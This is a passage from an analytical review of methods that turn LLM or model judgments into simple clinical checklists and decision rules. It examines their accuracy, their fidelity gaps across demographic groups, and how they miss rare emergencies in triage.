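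If the label for "disease" actually marked the healthy patients, the false positives and false negatives would be swapped. GPT-4o's rules would have missed 5 of 28 people with heart disease. Claude's would have missed 9, making them more dangerous even though they were more accurate overall.

The paper describes a single test set for all the methods, but the published rates for the statistical methods fit a test set with 29 positive cases, not 33. The true gap between the rules and the statistical methods is therefore uncertain.

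The prompt told the LLMs not to bring in outside medical knowledge, so rules that follow reversed labels would comply with it. A cardiologist who read the rules would probably notice the reversal quickly, which is a good argument for readable rules, provided someone reads them. Alaswad and colleagues state that they didn't formally evaluate the rules' clinical validity.

### Testing each proposed rule on patient data

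Both of these studies used the LLM's rules as they came. AgentScore, the method that Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues used to build the cystic fibrosis checklist, tests them first. The LLM is GPT-5 in the main experiments, and it receives the names of the variables and summary statistics, but no individual records. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-5 proposes a small batch of yes-or-no rules in a fixed grammar. A rule may be a threshold, a range, a category, a ratio or difference of two measurements, a change over time, a count of other findings, or a short combination with "and" or "or".
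2. Software tests each rule by itself on patient data and drops it if its AUROC is below 0.60.
3. Software drops rules that nearly duplicate an earlier one.
4. A separate call to the LLM rejects rules that make no clinical sense. This step can't add or alter a rule.
5. After up to 100 rounds of proposals, the LLM picks at most six of the surviving rules. Software scores the checklist, the LLM adds or removes rules, and the version that does best on a separate set of patients wins.
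6. Software sets the number of points that raises a flag.

In symbols, where each rule r gives 1 if the patient x meets it and 0 if not, and τ is the threshold:

S(x) = r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + rₘ(x)

flag the patient if S(x) ≥ τ

The cystic fibrosis checklist has four rules, and τ is 2. If a patient's FEV₁ has fallen from a five-year best of 62% of the predicted value to 45%, she scores one point for the fall and another for being at or below 50%, so the checklist classes her as high risk. She doesn't need a point from the antibiotic rule, which requires at least 15 days of intravenous treatment in hospital or 20 at home. The paper's main text describes the checklist as a one-year mortality score, but the checklist's caption and the table of tasks both give three years, so three is probably right.

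Step 3 measures the overlap between two rules among the patients who had the outcome, in this case death. It divides the number of these patients whom both rules flag by the number whom at least one flags. The software drops a new rule if the overlap is above 0.90 or 0.95 (the paper gives both figures), unless the rule adds enough to make up for it. This limit explains how the nested 30% and 50% items could both end up on the cystic fibrosis checklist. Their overlap is the share of deaths in the 50% group that were also in the 30% group, so the software keeps both rules unless that share is above the limit.

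Step 6 picks the threshold with the highest value of sensitivity + specificity − 1. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the checklist flags, and specificity is the share of the others whom it doesn't flag. When the outcome is death, this formula gives missing 10% of the deaths the same weight as raising false alarms for 10% of the survivors. A hospital that considers a missed death much worse than a false alarm would want a lower threshold, and the method allows other formulas.

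### How well do the checklists predict?

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested AgentScore on eight tasks from two American hospital databases. The tasks included predicting death in hospital, acute kidney injury, long stays and the need for drugs to raise blood pressure. The table gives the mean AUROC against what actually happened to the patients:

| Method | What a person would have to apply | Mean AUROC |
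| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | Up to four questions in sequence | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | A weighted sum with decimals | 0.72 |
| AutoScore | A table of points, up to 100 in total | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | Up to six items worth one point each | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | A few items worth +1 or −1 | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | A few items worth +1 or −1 | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists | Up to six items worth one point each | 0.62 |
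| LLM without the checks | Rules straight from the LLM | 0.59 |

The checklists scored only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the decision tree and logistic regression. The checks made a much larger difference, since the LLM's rules scored 0.59 without them, not far above chance. The LLM also helped. Optimal Checklists, which builds the same kind of checklist without an LLM, scored 0.62. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-4o or the open model DeepSeek V3.2 lowered the results only slightly.

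Results varied by task, from 0.59 for predicting long stays among lung cancer patients to 0.81 for predicting deaths among patients with atrial fibrillation. The 0.79 for acute kidney injury may overstate how well the method predicts it, because some of the blood tests the method could use may have shown an injury that had already happened. Those tests came from up to 245 hours after admission, and one item on the printed checklist is a high level of creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to diagnose the condition.

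An odd rule can pass both the statistical checks and the LLM's own plausibility check. For example, the printed checklist for deaths from heart failure gives a point for a creatinine level between 1.5 and 5.0. A patient whose level rises from 4.9 to 5.1 loses the point, although a higher level usually means worse kidney function. Patients with very high levels may often be on long-term dialysis, which could explain the pattern in the data, but a nurse using the checklist wouldn't know that.

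A more general problem is that an item scores zero when its value is missing and the software can't fill it in reliably. This makes a patient whom nobody has examined look low-risk, though Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call it conservative. The Melbourne triage system would have rated the same patient as uncertain.

For external validation, the researchers built one checklist on British cystic fibrosis patients and tested it on Canadian ones. They built another on intensive-care patients at one hospital and tested it at a second. The checklists beat the established scores on both tests:

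- For cystic fibrosis, the AUROC was 0.601, which is weak, though better than the guideline for referring patients for a lung transplant. The share of positive cases was 4.9% in the British data and 32.0% in the Canadian data, so the two registries may not have recorded quite the same outcome.
- For deaths in intensive care, the AUROC was 0.738, ahead of two scores from 1984 and 1996. But Optimal Checklists, which uses no LLM, reached 0.759.

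Eighteen clinicians from six countries also compared four AgentScore checklists with scores from FasterRisk. They would rather deploy the AgentScore version in 81% of the comparisons, and in 71% they expected it to be easier to use at the bedside. Overall, 12 clinicians preferred AgentScore, one preferred FasterRisk and five had no preference.

The researchers had told the clinicians to assume that both kinds of score predicted equally well. The FasterRisk scores the clinicians saw had weights such as +3 and +5, but the versions in the accuracy test could use only +1 and −1. FasterRisk might have predicted better without that restriction, so the review doesn't show that clinicians would give up accuracy for simplicity. The review also collected only opinions, and nobody used the checklists on patients (a later section covers live testing).

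The clinicians rated their trust in AI-made scores at 2.7 out of 5 on average, and at 4.4 if the score had been validated on 50,000 patients elsewhere.

AgentScore has no fairness constraint. None of its six steps compares a rule's performance between men and women or across ethnic groups, so a rule that works well on average can pass every check and still fail for one group. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues say that auditing for such differences is essential before anyone uses a checklist.

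### Revising a program of rules

AgentScore chooses among finished rules, while Medical Heuristic Learning, a method from Xu and colleagues, has the LLM revise its rules in response to their mistakes. The rules are written as a short Python program that either follows branches like a decision tree or adds up points. The LLM was DeepSeek-V4-Pro in most of the experiments.

The LLM drafts the first program from two tables. One summarises how each variable is distributed in the training data and how strongly it is linked to the outcome. The LLM writes the other from its medical knowledge, suggesting a threshold and a reason for each variable.

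Software then runs the program on the training cases and returns a list of cases that the program gets wrong and a second list of cases that the previous version got right but this one gets wrong. The LLM makes a small edit to the program and explains it. The software keeps every working version, even if it is worse than the last, and at the end selects the one that scored best on separate validation cases.

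In one example from a critical-care database, the first version caught about 95% of the positive cases but correctly ruled out only about 15% of the negative ones. The software chose the ninth revision, which balanced the two rates much better. A reviewer can read all ten versions and the reason for each change.

Xu and colleagues emphasise the method's results with little data. They compared it with ten others on two tasks, predicting depression from blood chemistry in UK Biobank and a task from the critical-care database. Half of the test cases were positive, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy against the recorded outcomes:

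| Task and number of training cases | Program written by the LLM | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depression, 10 | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Depression, 100 | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| Depression, 3,000 | 56.1% | 68.8% |
| Critical care, 10 | 64.1% | 58.2% |
| Critical care, 100 | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Critical care, 3,000 | 70.5% | 75.8% |

The program had the highest accuracy only on critical care with 10 training cases. The claim that it has an advantage on both tasks relies on its F₁ score. For depression with 10 training cases, that score was 0.623, second only to the 0.667 of a method that failed completely, predicting "yes" for everyone. On a test set like this one, a rule can get a high F₁ score simply by predicting "yes" often.

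The small-data results also needed more data than the table suggests. Even with only 10 training cases, the software used 1,000 labelled validation cases to choose the final version, which a hospital with only 10 labelled cases couldn't do.

The results on imbalanced data have similar limits. With 1,000 training cases for depression and 50 negatives for every positive, most of the other methods labelled almost everyone negative, while the LLM's program correctly identified 37.7% of the positive cases and 74.9% of the negative ones. On the critical-care data, it was the only method to correctly identify more than 40% of each class when either class outnumbered the other by 50 to 1.

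But the researchers didn't let the other methods give extra weight to the rare class, a standard remedy. The validation cases used to choose the program and the test cases both had equal numbers of positives and negatives. In a population with one positive for every 50 negatives, the depression program would raise about 33 false alarms for each case it caught.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues had the LLM revise a program after its variables changed. Doctors used to define sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by one set of criteria (SIRS) and now use another (SOFA). The original program was trained on data with the old criteria, and the LLM revised it using 40 cases with the new ones. The revised program had an F₁ score of 0.685, compared with 0.665 for a program written from scratch on the same 40 cases. Its accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 59.1% from scratch. It caught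 more cases of sepsis but raised more false alarms, so its F₁ score was higher mostly because it answered yes more often.

The choice of LLM had a similar effect. GPT-5.5's depression rules correctly identified 89.9% of the positive cases but only 19.2% of the negative ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.7-Max wrote more balanced rules. A hospital that switches LLMs may therefore unintentionally get a more or less cautious rule.

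Xu and colleagues also tested how much the rules depend on the LLM's medical knowledge by leaving out one or both of the starting tables. With 3,000 critical-care cases, the program was right 71.2% of the time when the LLM had only the statistics, 62.9% when it had only its own medical notes, and 70.5% when it had both. With 10 cases, having both helped most. With enough cases, then, the rules mainly reflect the data, which is another reason not to read them as a record of how the LLM would judge a patient.

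### Turning guidelines into decision trees

Much of medicine is already written down as rules in guidelines and textbooks. A language model can turn a passage from one of these into a decision tree. The medical content comes from the passage, so the model only has to extract it.

In *Generative Models for Automatic Medical Decision Rule Extraction from Text*, He, Tang and Wang (2024) tested how well language models extract decision trees from Chinese textbooks and guidelines covering about 200 diseases. They compared the models' trees with trees that human annotators had drawn and clinical experts had checked. A tree counted as correct only if its structure and every node matched. The best system, which combined the votes of several specially trained models, got 67% of the trees right, compared with 55% for the best earlier method. GPT-3.5, given five examples but no special training, got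 22% to 28% right, depending on the output format.

Small errors add up quickly under this standard. The best system scored about 95% on individual facts, such as which drug treats which condition. If each fact independently has a 95% chance of being right, a tree with eight facts will be completely right only about 66% of the time.

A follow-up paper, *FT-MDT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, on a related collection called Text2MDT. The model got 55% of whole trees right when it worked directly from the text. The paper also reports 77%, but only for the last step, in which the model assembles the tree. GPT-4 scored 67% on that step without special training. The 55% isn't necessarily a decline from the 67% reported in 2024, because the test data differed and the earlier figure came from several models voting together.

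These models are old by 2026 standards, and a current one might do much better. Whole-tree accuracy is also a crude measure for a hospital because it counts harmless and dangerous errors the same. He and colleagues' dataset includes cautions as well as symptoms and drugs, so a tree missing one fact might lack a minor symptom or the warning that a drug is unsafe for the patient. A clinician would have to compare each tree with the original passage to find out which.

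## For which people do the rules disagree with the model?

If a rule agrees with the model on 93% of patients, the other 7% could be mostly women, people over 80, or members of one ethnic group, and the overall figure would not show this. The main direct evidence comes from a 2022 audit by Balagopalan and colleagues, who defined two measures of how much fidelity, or agreement with the model, differs between groups and applied them to four datasets.

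### Two measures of a fidelity gap

The worst-group gap is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity in the group where it is lowest. The between-group gap is the average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups. If F is the overall fidelity and Fⱼ the fidelity in group j:

worst-group gap = F − (lowest Fⱼ)

between-group gap = average of |Fⱼ − Fₖ| over all pairs of groups j and k

Suppose a hospital tests a rule on 1,000 patients from three groups:

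| Group | Patients | Rule agrees with teacher | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| B | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| C | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| All | 1,000 | 934 | 93.4% |

The worst-group gap is 93.4 − 78 = 15.4 points. The three pairs differ by 5, 17 and 12 points, and the between-group gap is the mean of these differences, 11.3 points.

The worst-group gap can look small when the group with the lowest fidelity is large, because a large group pulls the average towards its own fidelity. In one of the audit's tests on census data, fidelity was 4.5 points lower for the larger sex group than for the smaller one, but the worst-group gap was 1.5 points.

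Both gaps can also be measured with AUROC instead of the share of cases, using the teacher's yes-or-no answers in place of the true outcomes.

### The 2022 audit

The four datasets covered:

- 21,139 intensive-care patients, to predict who dies there, compared by sex
- 6,150 criminal defendants, to predict who reoffends, compared by race (the records come from the dispute over the COMPAS risk score, which a later section covers)
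- 20,427 law students, to predict who passes the bar exam, compared across five racial groups
- 48,842 adults in a census, to predict who earns over $50,000, compared by sex

The teachers were two small models, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer. The surrogates were a shallow decision tree and an additive model, which draws one curve for each variable and adds the curves together. None of the models received the patient's or defendant's sex or race. The researchers trained the teacher on 50% of each dataset and the surrogate on 30%, and used the last 10% for testing.

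The table gives the results for the trees, with AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100. All the figures measure fidelity.

| Data | Teacher | Overall fidelity (AUROC) | Between-group gap (AUROC) | Between-group gap (share of cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care | Logistic regression | 84.6 | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Intensive care | Neural network | 73.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Defendants | Logistic regression | 98.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
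| Defendants | Neural network | 98.9 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Law students | Logistic regression | 98.3 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Law students | Neural network | 91.1 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Census | Logistic regression | 96.1 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Census | Neural network | 95.9 | 0.6 | 3.4 |

The most worrying result for a hospital is the 8.1-point gap between the sexes in intensive care. The teacher's own AUROC for predicting actual deaths differed by only 3.6 points between the sexes. A hospital that checked only the teacher for bias would have found the smaller gap and could have assumed that the tree was no worse. (The two figures can't be added, since one measures accuracy and the other fidelity.)

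The same tree looks almost equally faithful for each group, with a gap of 1.2 points, if fidelity is the share of all cases on which the tree and the teacher agree. The teacher predicted survival for about 96% of the patients, so this measure reveals little about the few it flags. A hospital that reports fidelity by group should therefore report it separately for the flagged patients.

The gaps for defendants were much smaller than in intensive care when measured by AUROC, probably because the data had only six variables and the trees copied the original models almost completely. But the tree that copied the neural network had a gap of 2.3 points in the share of cases where the two disagreed, slightly more than the 2.0 in intensive care.

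The largest worst-group gap for any tree or additive model in the main audit was 13.5 points, for an additive model that copied the neural network on the law-school data. The tree's worst-group gap there was 11.5 points.

### How copying can create a bias

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved a theorem that links fidelity to a common measure of fairness, the difference between two groups in the share of people flagged. Give each patient an error of −1 if the rules miss someone whom the teacher flags, +1 if they flag someone whom the teacher doesn't, and 0 if the two agree. Then:

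rules' difference in flag rates = teacher's difference in flag rates + difference in average error

The rules' answer is the teacher's answer plus the error, so within each group the rules' average is the teacher's average plus the average error. Subtracting one group's averages from the other's gives the result.

Suppose a teacher model flags 20% of women and 20% of men as urgent, and the rules flag 14% of women and 21% of men. The rules' average error is −6 points for women and +1 for men, which creates a 7-point gap in flagging rates that the teacher model did not have.

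Because the errors have signs, misses and false alarms cancel out, and so the difference in flag rates can be large when the fidelity gap is small, or the reverse. Here are two invented sets of rules that copy the same teacher, with numbers per 100 people:

| Rules | Group | Teacher flags | Rules miss | Rules add | Rules flag | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set 1 | Women | 20 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 94% |
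| Set 1 | Men | 20 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 95% |
| Set 2 | Women | 20 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 82% |
| Set 2 | Men | 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 98% |

Set 1 has almost the same fidelity for both sexes but flags far fewer women. Set 2 flags both sexes equally often but misses nearly half of the women whom the teacher would flag. A hospital that compared only fidelity or only flag rates between the sexes would miss one of these problems.

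By the same theorem, a surrogate can pass on all of its teacher's bias. When engineers fit a formula by ordinary least squares and include race as a variable, the average error for each racial group is zero on the fitting data. The formula therefore reproduces the teacher's average difference between the groups, so a small fidelity gap is desirable only if the teacher's judgments are worth copying. Han and colleagues fitted formulas of this kind to LLMs' estimates of lung function. Their formula for GPT-4 estimated lung capacity to be 0.162 litres lower for Black women than for white women of the same age and height, and 0.013 litres lower for Black men than for white men. Professional guidelines have rejected such adjustments.

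Balagopalan and colleagues estimated the practical effect of fidelity gaps by simulating an admissions officer who sees a model's prediction about a law-school applicant and a simple explanation that may not match the model. Larger fidelity gaps between men and women led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. They estimated that this would lead to wrong decisions on over 200 of about 60,000 applications a year. The estimate is rough, because they took some of the officer's error rates from a study of beer reviews and assumed the others. It may also understate the effect of a rule that replaces the model it was distilled from, since staff would no longer see that model's prediction.

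### What causes the gaps?

A shortage of features may be one cause of the fidelity gaps, which matters for a one-page rule with perhaps six items. The evidence is clearest for LIME and SHAP, two methods that fit a small formula around each prediction. On the intensive-care data, their gaps grew as they used fewer features. SHAP has no gap when it uses every feature, because it then matches the teacher exactly. For decision trees, the gap sometimes rose and sometimes fell as features were added, so adding items to a tree won't necessarily make it fairer.

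In the audit, small group size only partly explained where the rules disagreed with the model. The largest gaps came from the law-school data, which had five groups of very different sizes. But across the 16 combinations of dataset, teacher and surrogate, agreement was worst for the largest group seven times, the smallest six times and one in between three times. In the intensive-care data, it was always worst for the sex with fewer patients. A hospital therefore can't guess from group size which group to check.

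Rare outcomes have a stronger effect. About 95% of the law students passed the bar exam. In the main audit, the researchers balanced the numbers of passes and failures before training the teachers. Without that step, the gap for a tree copying the neural network rose from 5.8 to 21.7 points of AUROC. Part of this increase is noise, because the teachers then predicted failure for fewer than 1% of students, and an AUROC that depends on so few people is unstable.

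Xu and colleagues show how quickly a rule learner can lose a rare class altogether. They trained APLR, a conventional method, on critical-care records with fewer and fewer positive cases, and tested each version on 1,500 positive cases:

| Positives to negatives in training | Positive cases caught |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 72% |
| 1 to 2 | 55% |
| 1 to 5 | 37% |
| 1 to 10 | 14% |
| 1 to 50 | 0% |

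These figures measure accuracy, and there was no teacher. But a surrogate learns from its teacher's answers in the same way, so if a teacher flags 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones, the surrogate will probably lose the flags for younger patients first.

The last suspected cause is that other variables can reveal a person's group to a model. Balagopalan and colleagues withheld sex and race, but the remaining variables predicted them better than chance in all four datasets. To test whether this mattered, the researchers kept only ten intensive-care variables that had no measurable link to sex. The gap in the share of cases fell to 0.6 points or less, but the AUROC gap for a tree copying the logistic regression fell only from 8.1 to 6.6 points.

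### Do the remedies work?

The standard remedy is to rebalance the training data by repeating cases from the smaller groups until every group has the same number. Balagopalan and colleagues tried this on the trees, and it didn't reliably reduce the gaps. On the intensive-care data, it looked promising when the teacher was the neural network but substantially increased the gap when the teacher was the logistic regression.

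Training the teacher on balanced groups had mixed results too. It lowered the intensive-care gap from 8.1 to 5.8 points for the tree that copied the logistic regression, but raised the law-school gap from 5.8 to 10.8 for the tree that copied the neural network.

A method called Just Train Twice worked better. It trains a model once, finds the cases the model gets wrong, and trains again with extra weight on those cases. It reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets when the teacher was a neural network, but the researchers tried it only with LIME, not with trees.

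They also tried to make the teacher fairer by training neural networks to predict the outcome while making it hard for a second model to guess the person's group from the predictions. For trees on the intensive-care data, the gap in the share of cases fell from 2.0 to 1.6 points, but the AUROC gap rose from 3.0 to 4.1. On the law-school data, the gap in the share of cases fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the fairer teacher was far less accurate, with an AUROC of 62.4 compared with 82.9.

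Changing the form of the rule made the biggest difference. On the intensive-care data, an additive model copied the logistic regression with a gap of 0.4 points, compared with 8.1 for the tree. A logistic regression is a weighted sum, so an additive model can copy it almost exactly. A scorecard is also a sum, so it would probably have some of the same advantage, though rounding the weights and dropping variables would reduce it. The advantage also depends on the model being copied. With the neural network on the law-school data, the additive model's gap was about as large as the tree's.

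Engineers could also generate synthetic patients from the badly served group and have the teacher label them, much as TREPAN does for branches with too few cases. Nobody seems to have tested whether this closes a fidelity gap when the teacher is an LLM.

### Compressed networks and rare examples

Researchers noticed a similar problem earlier in neural networks shrunk to run on phones. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) studied pruning, which deletes most of a network's connections. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the pruned and unpruned networks disagreed about a small set of images, which people also found harder to label.

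In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) then looked at who was in such images. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Deleting 95% of the connections lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate of wrongly labelling people as blond rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%.

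These are relative increases, and the rates were already low. For men the rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, and for women from 4.1% to about 4.4%. The opposite error, failing to recognise blond people as blond, rose more for women: from 19% to about 27% of blond women, compared with 63% to about 68% of blond men. Whether pruning mainly hurts the rarer group therefore depends on which error one counts and how. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people with rare attributes are over-represented among the images on which the two kinds of network disagree.

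This suggests an easy check for a hospital that doesn't record ethnicity or disability reliably. Staff can run the teacher and the rule on the same records and read the cases where their outputs differ. Hooker and colleagues propose the same kind of audit because it needs no group labels.

Copying a network into a smaller one, instead of pruning it, also affects some classes more than others. In *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024), a small image model trained to copy a large one reached 80.0% overall accuracy, compared with the large model's 81.0%, but accuracy changed significantly in 184 of the 1,000 image classes. That number rose to 397 with a training setting that passed on less of the large model's uncertainty between classes. Engineers who copy an LLM could therefore try recording how often it gives each answer, rather than only its most common one.

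Some compression leaves fairness intact. *mFARM* (2025) stored the weights of medical LLMs with less numerical precision and found that their fairness scores held steady or improved. One model's score on one task rose from 0.674 to 0.956. But a better fairness score can mean that a model has become equally bad for everyone. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), several models that write chest X-ray reports had small gaps between groups but much lower overall quality.

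### Newer teachers, including language models

Two studies from 2026 compare results for different groups of people before and after copying a large neural network built for tabular data. Neither study copies an LLM, and both measure fairness against true outcomes rather than whether the copy agrees with the original in each case.

Tanna and colleagues compared groups on eight of their health datasets. The table gives the average gaps, in percentage points, for a teacher called TabPFN v2.6 and two copies of it:

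| Model | Gap in share flagged | Gap in error rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| Copy made of up to 300 trees | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Copy in the form of a small neural network | 10.8 | 16.2 |

The tree-based copy was slightly fairer than its teacher on both measures. The small neural network flagged the groups at more similar rates, but its errors were less evenly distributed across them. It was also a much weaker predictor, with an average AUROC of 0.782 compared with the teacher's 0.870. Most of the other teachers showed a similar pattern. Three hundred trees are far too many for a one-page rule. Tanna and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other patients or groups.

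In Dey and Kumar's *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), a small neural network kept 99.5% of its teacher's accuracy on the census data. However, the gap in error rates between racial groups widened from 0.431 to 0.490, while the gap between the sexes narrowed from 0.093 to 0.080. The test included only 2,000 people, so the smaller racial groups may have had too few people to measure the gap well.

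No published study appears to have measured fidelity by sex, age or ethnicity for simple rules that copy an LLM. The nearest ones break their results down in other ways:

- *SHIELD* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to train a small model that finds identifying details in clinical notes. The small model found fewer of them than its teacher in every category. It caught 94% of dates but only 55% of locations, which were also hard for the large models. This measures accuracy by type of text.
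- *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) measured the fidelity of simple explanations of LLMs' answers to school exam questions. It was above 90% in psychology, world history and microeconomics, and lower in physics, chemistry and computer science.
- *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* does compare patients, but measures accuracy. A LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters read clinical notes about equally well for all groups. One with 3 billion scored 0.83 on the F₁ measure for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients, though some groups were very small.

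The gaps may be larger with LLMs because complicated teachers are harder to copy, but this is only a guess. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the LLM-written formulas fitted neural networks less well than they fitted the other clinical models. In the 2022 audit, however, the largest gap in intensive care came from the simpler teacher.

An LLM's answers vary, which also complicates the measurement. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) recommends dividing the rule's agreement with the LLM by the LLM's agreement with itself when asked again. Suppose a rule agrees with an LLM on 90% of younger patients and 81% of older ones. If the LLM agrees with itself on 95% of the younger patients and 85% of the older ones, the ratios are 0.947 and 0.953. The 9-point gap then comes from the LLM's inconsistency about older patients, and refitting the rule wouldn't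 remove it. A hospital would still want to know, before copying the LLM, that its decisions are less predictable for older patients.

### Moving the rules to another hospital

A rule can also fit patients at one hospital but not at another. No published study seems to have measured whether a rule that matches an LLM's judgments at one hospital still matches them at another.

The closest experiment used house prices. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network on Californian districts in the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a weighted sum to its predictions. On similar districts, the sum accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions. Neither model had seen the poorest or richest tenth of districts in training. The sum accounted for only 28.9% of the variation in the poorest tenth, but still about 65% in the richest, where it also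 predicted actual prices better than the network did. The test on similar districts would not have revealed which of these two groups would have the lower agreement.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found a similar pattern in neural networks trained to copy other networks. The copies generally agreed with their teachers on familiar data but often differed widely from them on unfamiliar data. Some also amplified a bias that remained in the teacher.

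More is known about accuracy. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* reports that medical AI systems were right 82.9% of the time in the country or city where they were built and 74.1% elsewhere. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) moved prediction models between hospitals and found larger errors for patients who were less like those in the original data. In a new hospital, a teacher LLM and its surrogate might both become less accurate but still agree, or they might disagree more often.

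If the new hospital has access to the LLM, it could find out fairly easily by running the rules and the LLM on its own past records, without waiting for patient outcomes. Finding enough patients in each group is harder. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a sample of 600 records contains about 30 of them, and a fidelity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 380 patients from that group, or some 7,700 records if the hospital samples at random. Deliberately choosing records from the group would avoid most of that work.

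## Do the rules keep the behaviour that protects patients?

Suppose a teacher LLM calls 200 of 10,000 patients emergencies. The surrogate agrees with it on 9,750 of the other 9,800 patients, but on only 100 of the 200 emergencies. Its fidelity is 98.5%, yet it misses half of the emergencies. A rule that never raised an alarm would miss all 200, but its fidelity would be only half a percentage point lower, at 98.0%, because it would agree with the teacher on every other patient.

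### How a tree loses rare emergencies

Engineers usually set a minimum number of training cases for each leaf of a tree, so that the tree doesn't learn from a handful of chance cases. Suppose the minimum is 50, and the 200 emergencies are of ten kinds, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, with 20 cases each. A leaf that contains only one kind of emergency must then also contain at least 30 ordinary patients. Each leaf gives the teacher's most common answer for the cases in it, which here is "ordinary", so the tree misses all 20 emergencies.

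If five of the ten kinds of emergency share a sign, such as low oxygen, a single leaf can group those 100 emergencies and flag them. The other five kinds end up in separate leaves and are missed because non-emergencies outnumber them in each. This would produce the surrogate in the example above.

Counting each missed emergency ten times changes the vote in each of those five leaves to 200 against 30. The tree then flags all 50 patients in each leaf, 30 of them as false alarms. In general, if a missed emergency counts w times as much as a false alarm, the tree flags the patients in a leaf when the share of emergencies there is above 1/(1 + w), which is 9.1% for w = 10.

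| Rule | Emergencies caught, of 200 | False alarms | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never raise an alarm | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Plain majority vote | 100 | 50 | 98.5% |
| Missed emergencies count ten times | 200 | 200 | 98.0% |

Two of the rules have the same fidelity, although one catches every emergency and the other catches none. The rule with the highest fidelity misses half the emergencies, and a hospital choosing by fidelity would pick it.

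A limit on the number of questions has a similar effect. A tree that is three yes-or-no questions deep has at most eight leaves, so ten kinds of emergency can't each have their own leaf. Inventing extra patients for the teacher to label can help with the minimum leaf size, but only if the engineers know which rare kinds to invent.

All of this follows from how trees are built. *Derivation and Validation of a Simplified Clinical Prediction Rule for Identifying Children* (Rowe, Wiesendanger and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem with real patients. It used records of children with head injuries from 25 emergency departments in PECARN, an American research network. Its models learned from the children's outcomes rather than from a teacher model, so the results measure accuracy.

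In one test group of 13,557 children who were fully alert and had no sign of a skull fracture, 65 had an important brain injury. A decision tree, a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted set of trees each labelled every child uninjured, which was right for 99.5% of the children but missed all 65 injuries. In a group of 418 slightly less alert children, all four models missed all 26 injuries, and three of them wrongly flagged three children each. The researchers had tuned the models to avoid false alarms, so different tuning could have given a different result.

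### Emergencies described in the patient's own words

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with a tree-based triage tool on 10,030 emergency patients. The tool uses a regression formula, adjusted by a small tree, to estimate urgency from age, sex, two past illnesses, the type of complaint and a list of yes-or-no symptoms. The researchers fitted it to the ESI levels nurses had assigned, not to GPT-5.2's answers. The figures therefore measure accuracy against the nurses, who also had vital signs that neither GPT-5.2 nor the tool was given.

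| Patients | Under-triage by GPT-5.2 | Under-triage by the tree-based tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,030 | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Injuries | 14.2% | 48.6% |
| Acute neurological complaints | 26.3% | 58.3% |
| Level 1 (most urgent) | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Level 1, placed two or more levels too low | 1.9% | 45.1% |

The bottom row matters most for safety. GPT-5.2 usually placed the most urgent patients at level 2, which still means prompt care, but the tree-based tool placed nearly half of them at level 3 or a less urgent level. One likely cause is that the tool predicts an average level and rounds it. As 88% of the patients were at level 2 or 3, this pulls its predictions towards the middle. The tool may do worse on new patients, because the researchers tested it on the same patients they had fitted it to.

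Another likely cause is the loss of the patient's wording. In a further test, Heerschap and colleagues replaced the free-text complaint with a standard code from a list designed for primary care. GPT-5.2's under-triage rose from 13.1% to 27.6%. Its exact agreement with the nurses' triage level also rose, from 57.5% to 60.1%, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would have seen the change as an improvement.

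The study's simulated conversations show that the tree-based tool can miss warning signs that the LLM catches. In one case, a man in his sixties came in with back pain, and his record also mentioned leg weakness and bowel incontinence. In all 20 runs with GPT-5.2, both symptoms came up, and the LLM named a serious spinal cause and chose urgency level 2. The tree-based tool asked about such symptoms in every run but never recorded a "yes". It diagnosed low back pain and assigned level 3. The answers couldn't have changed that level, because the tool calculated it from the structured record.

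The other patient was a woman in her twenties with a fever, a headache and a stiff neck, which together can mean meningitis. The stiff neck came up in 19 of 20 conversations with GPT-5.2, which named meningitis in all 20. The tree-based tool asked about the stiff neck in only two and again chose level 3. The nurses had put both patients at level 1.

### Missing answers

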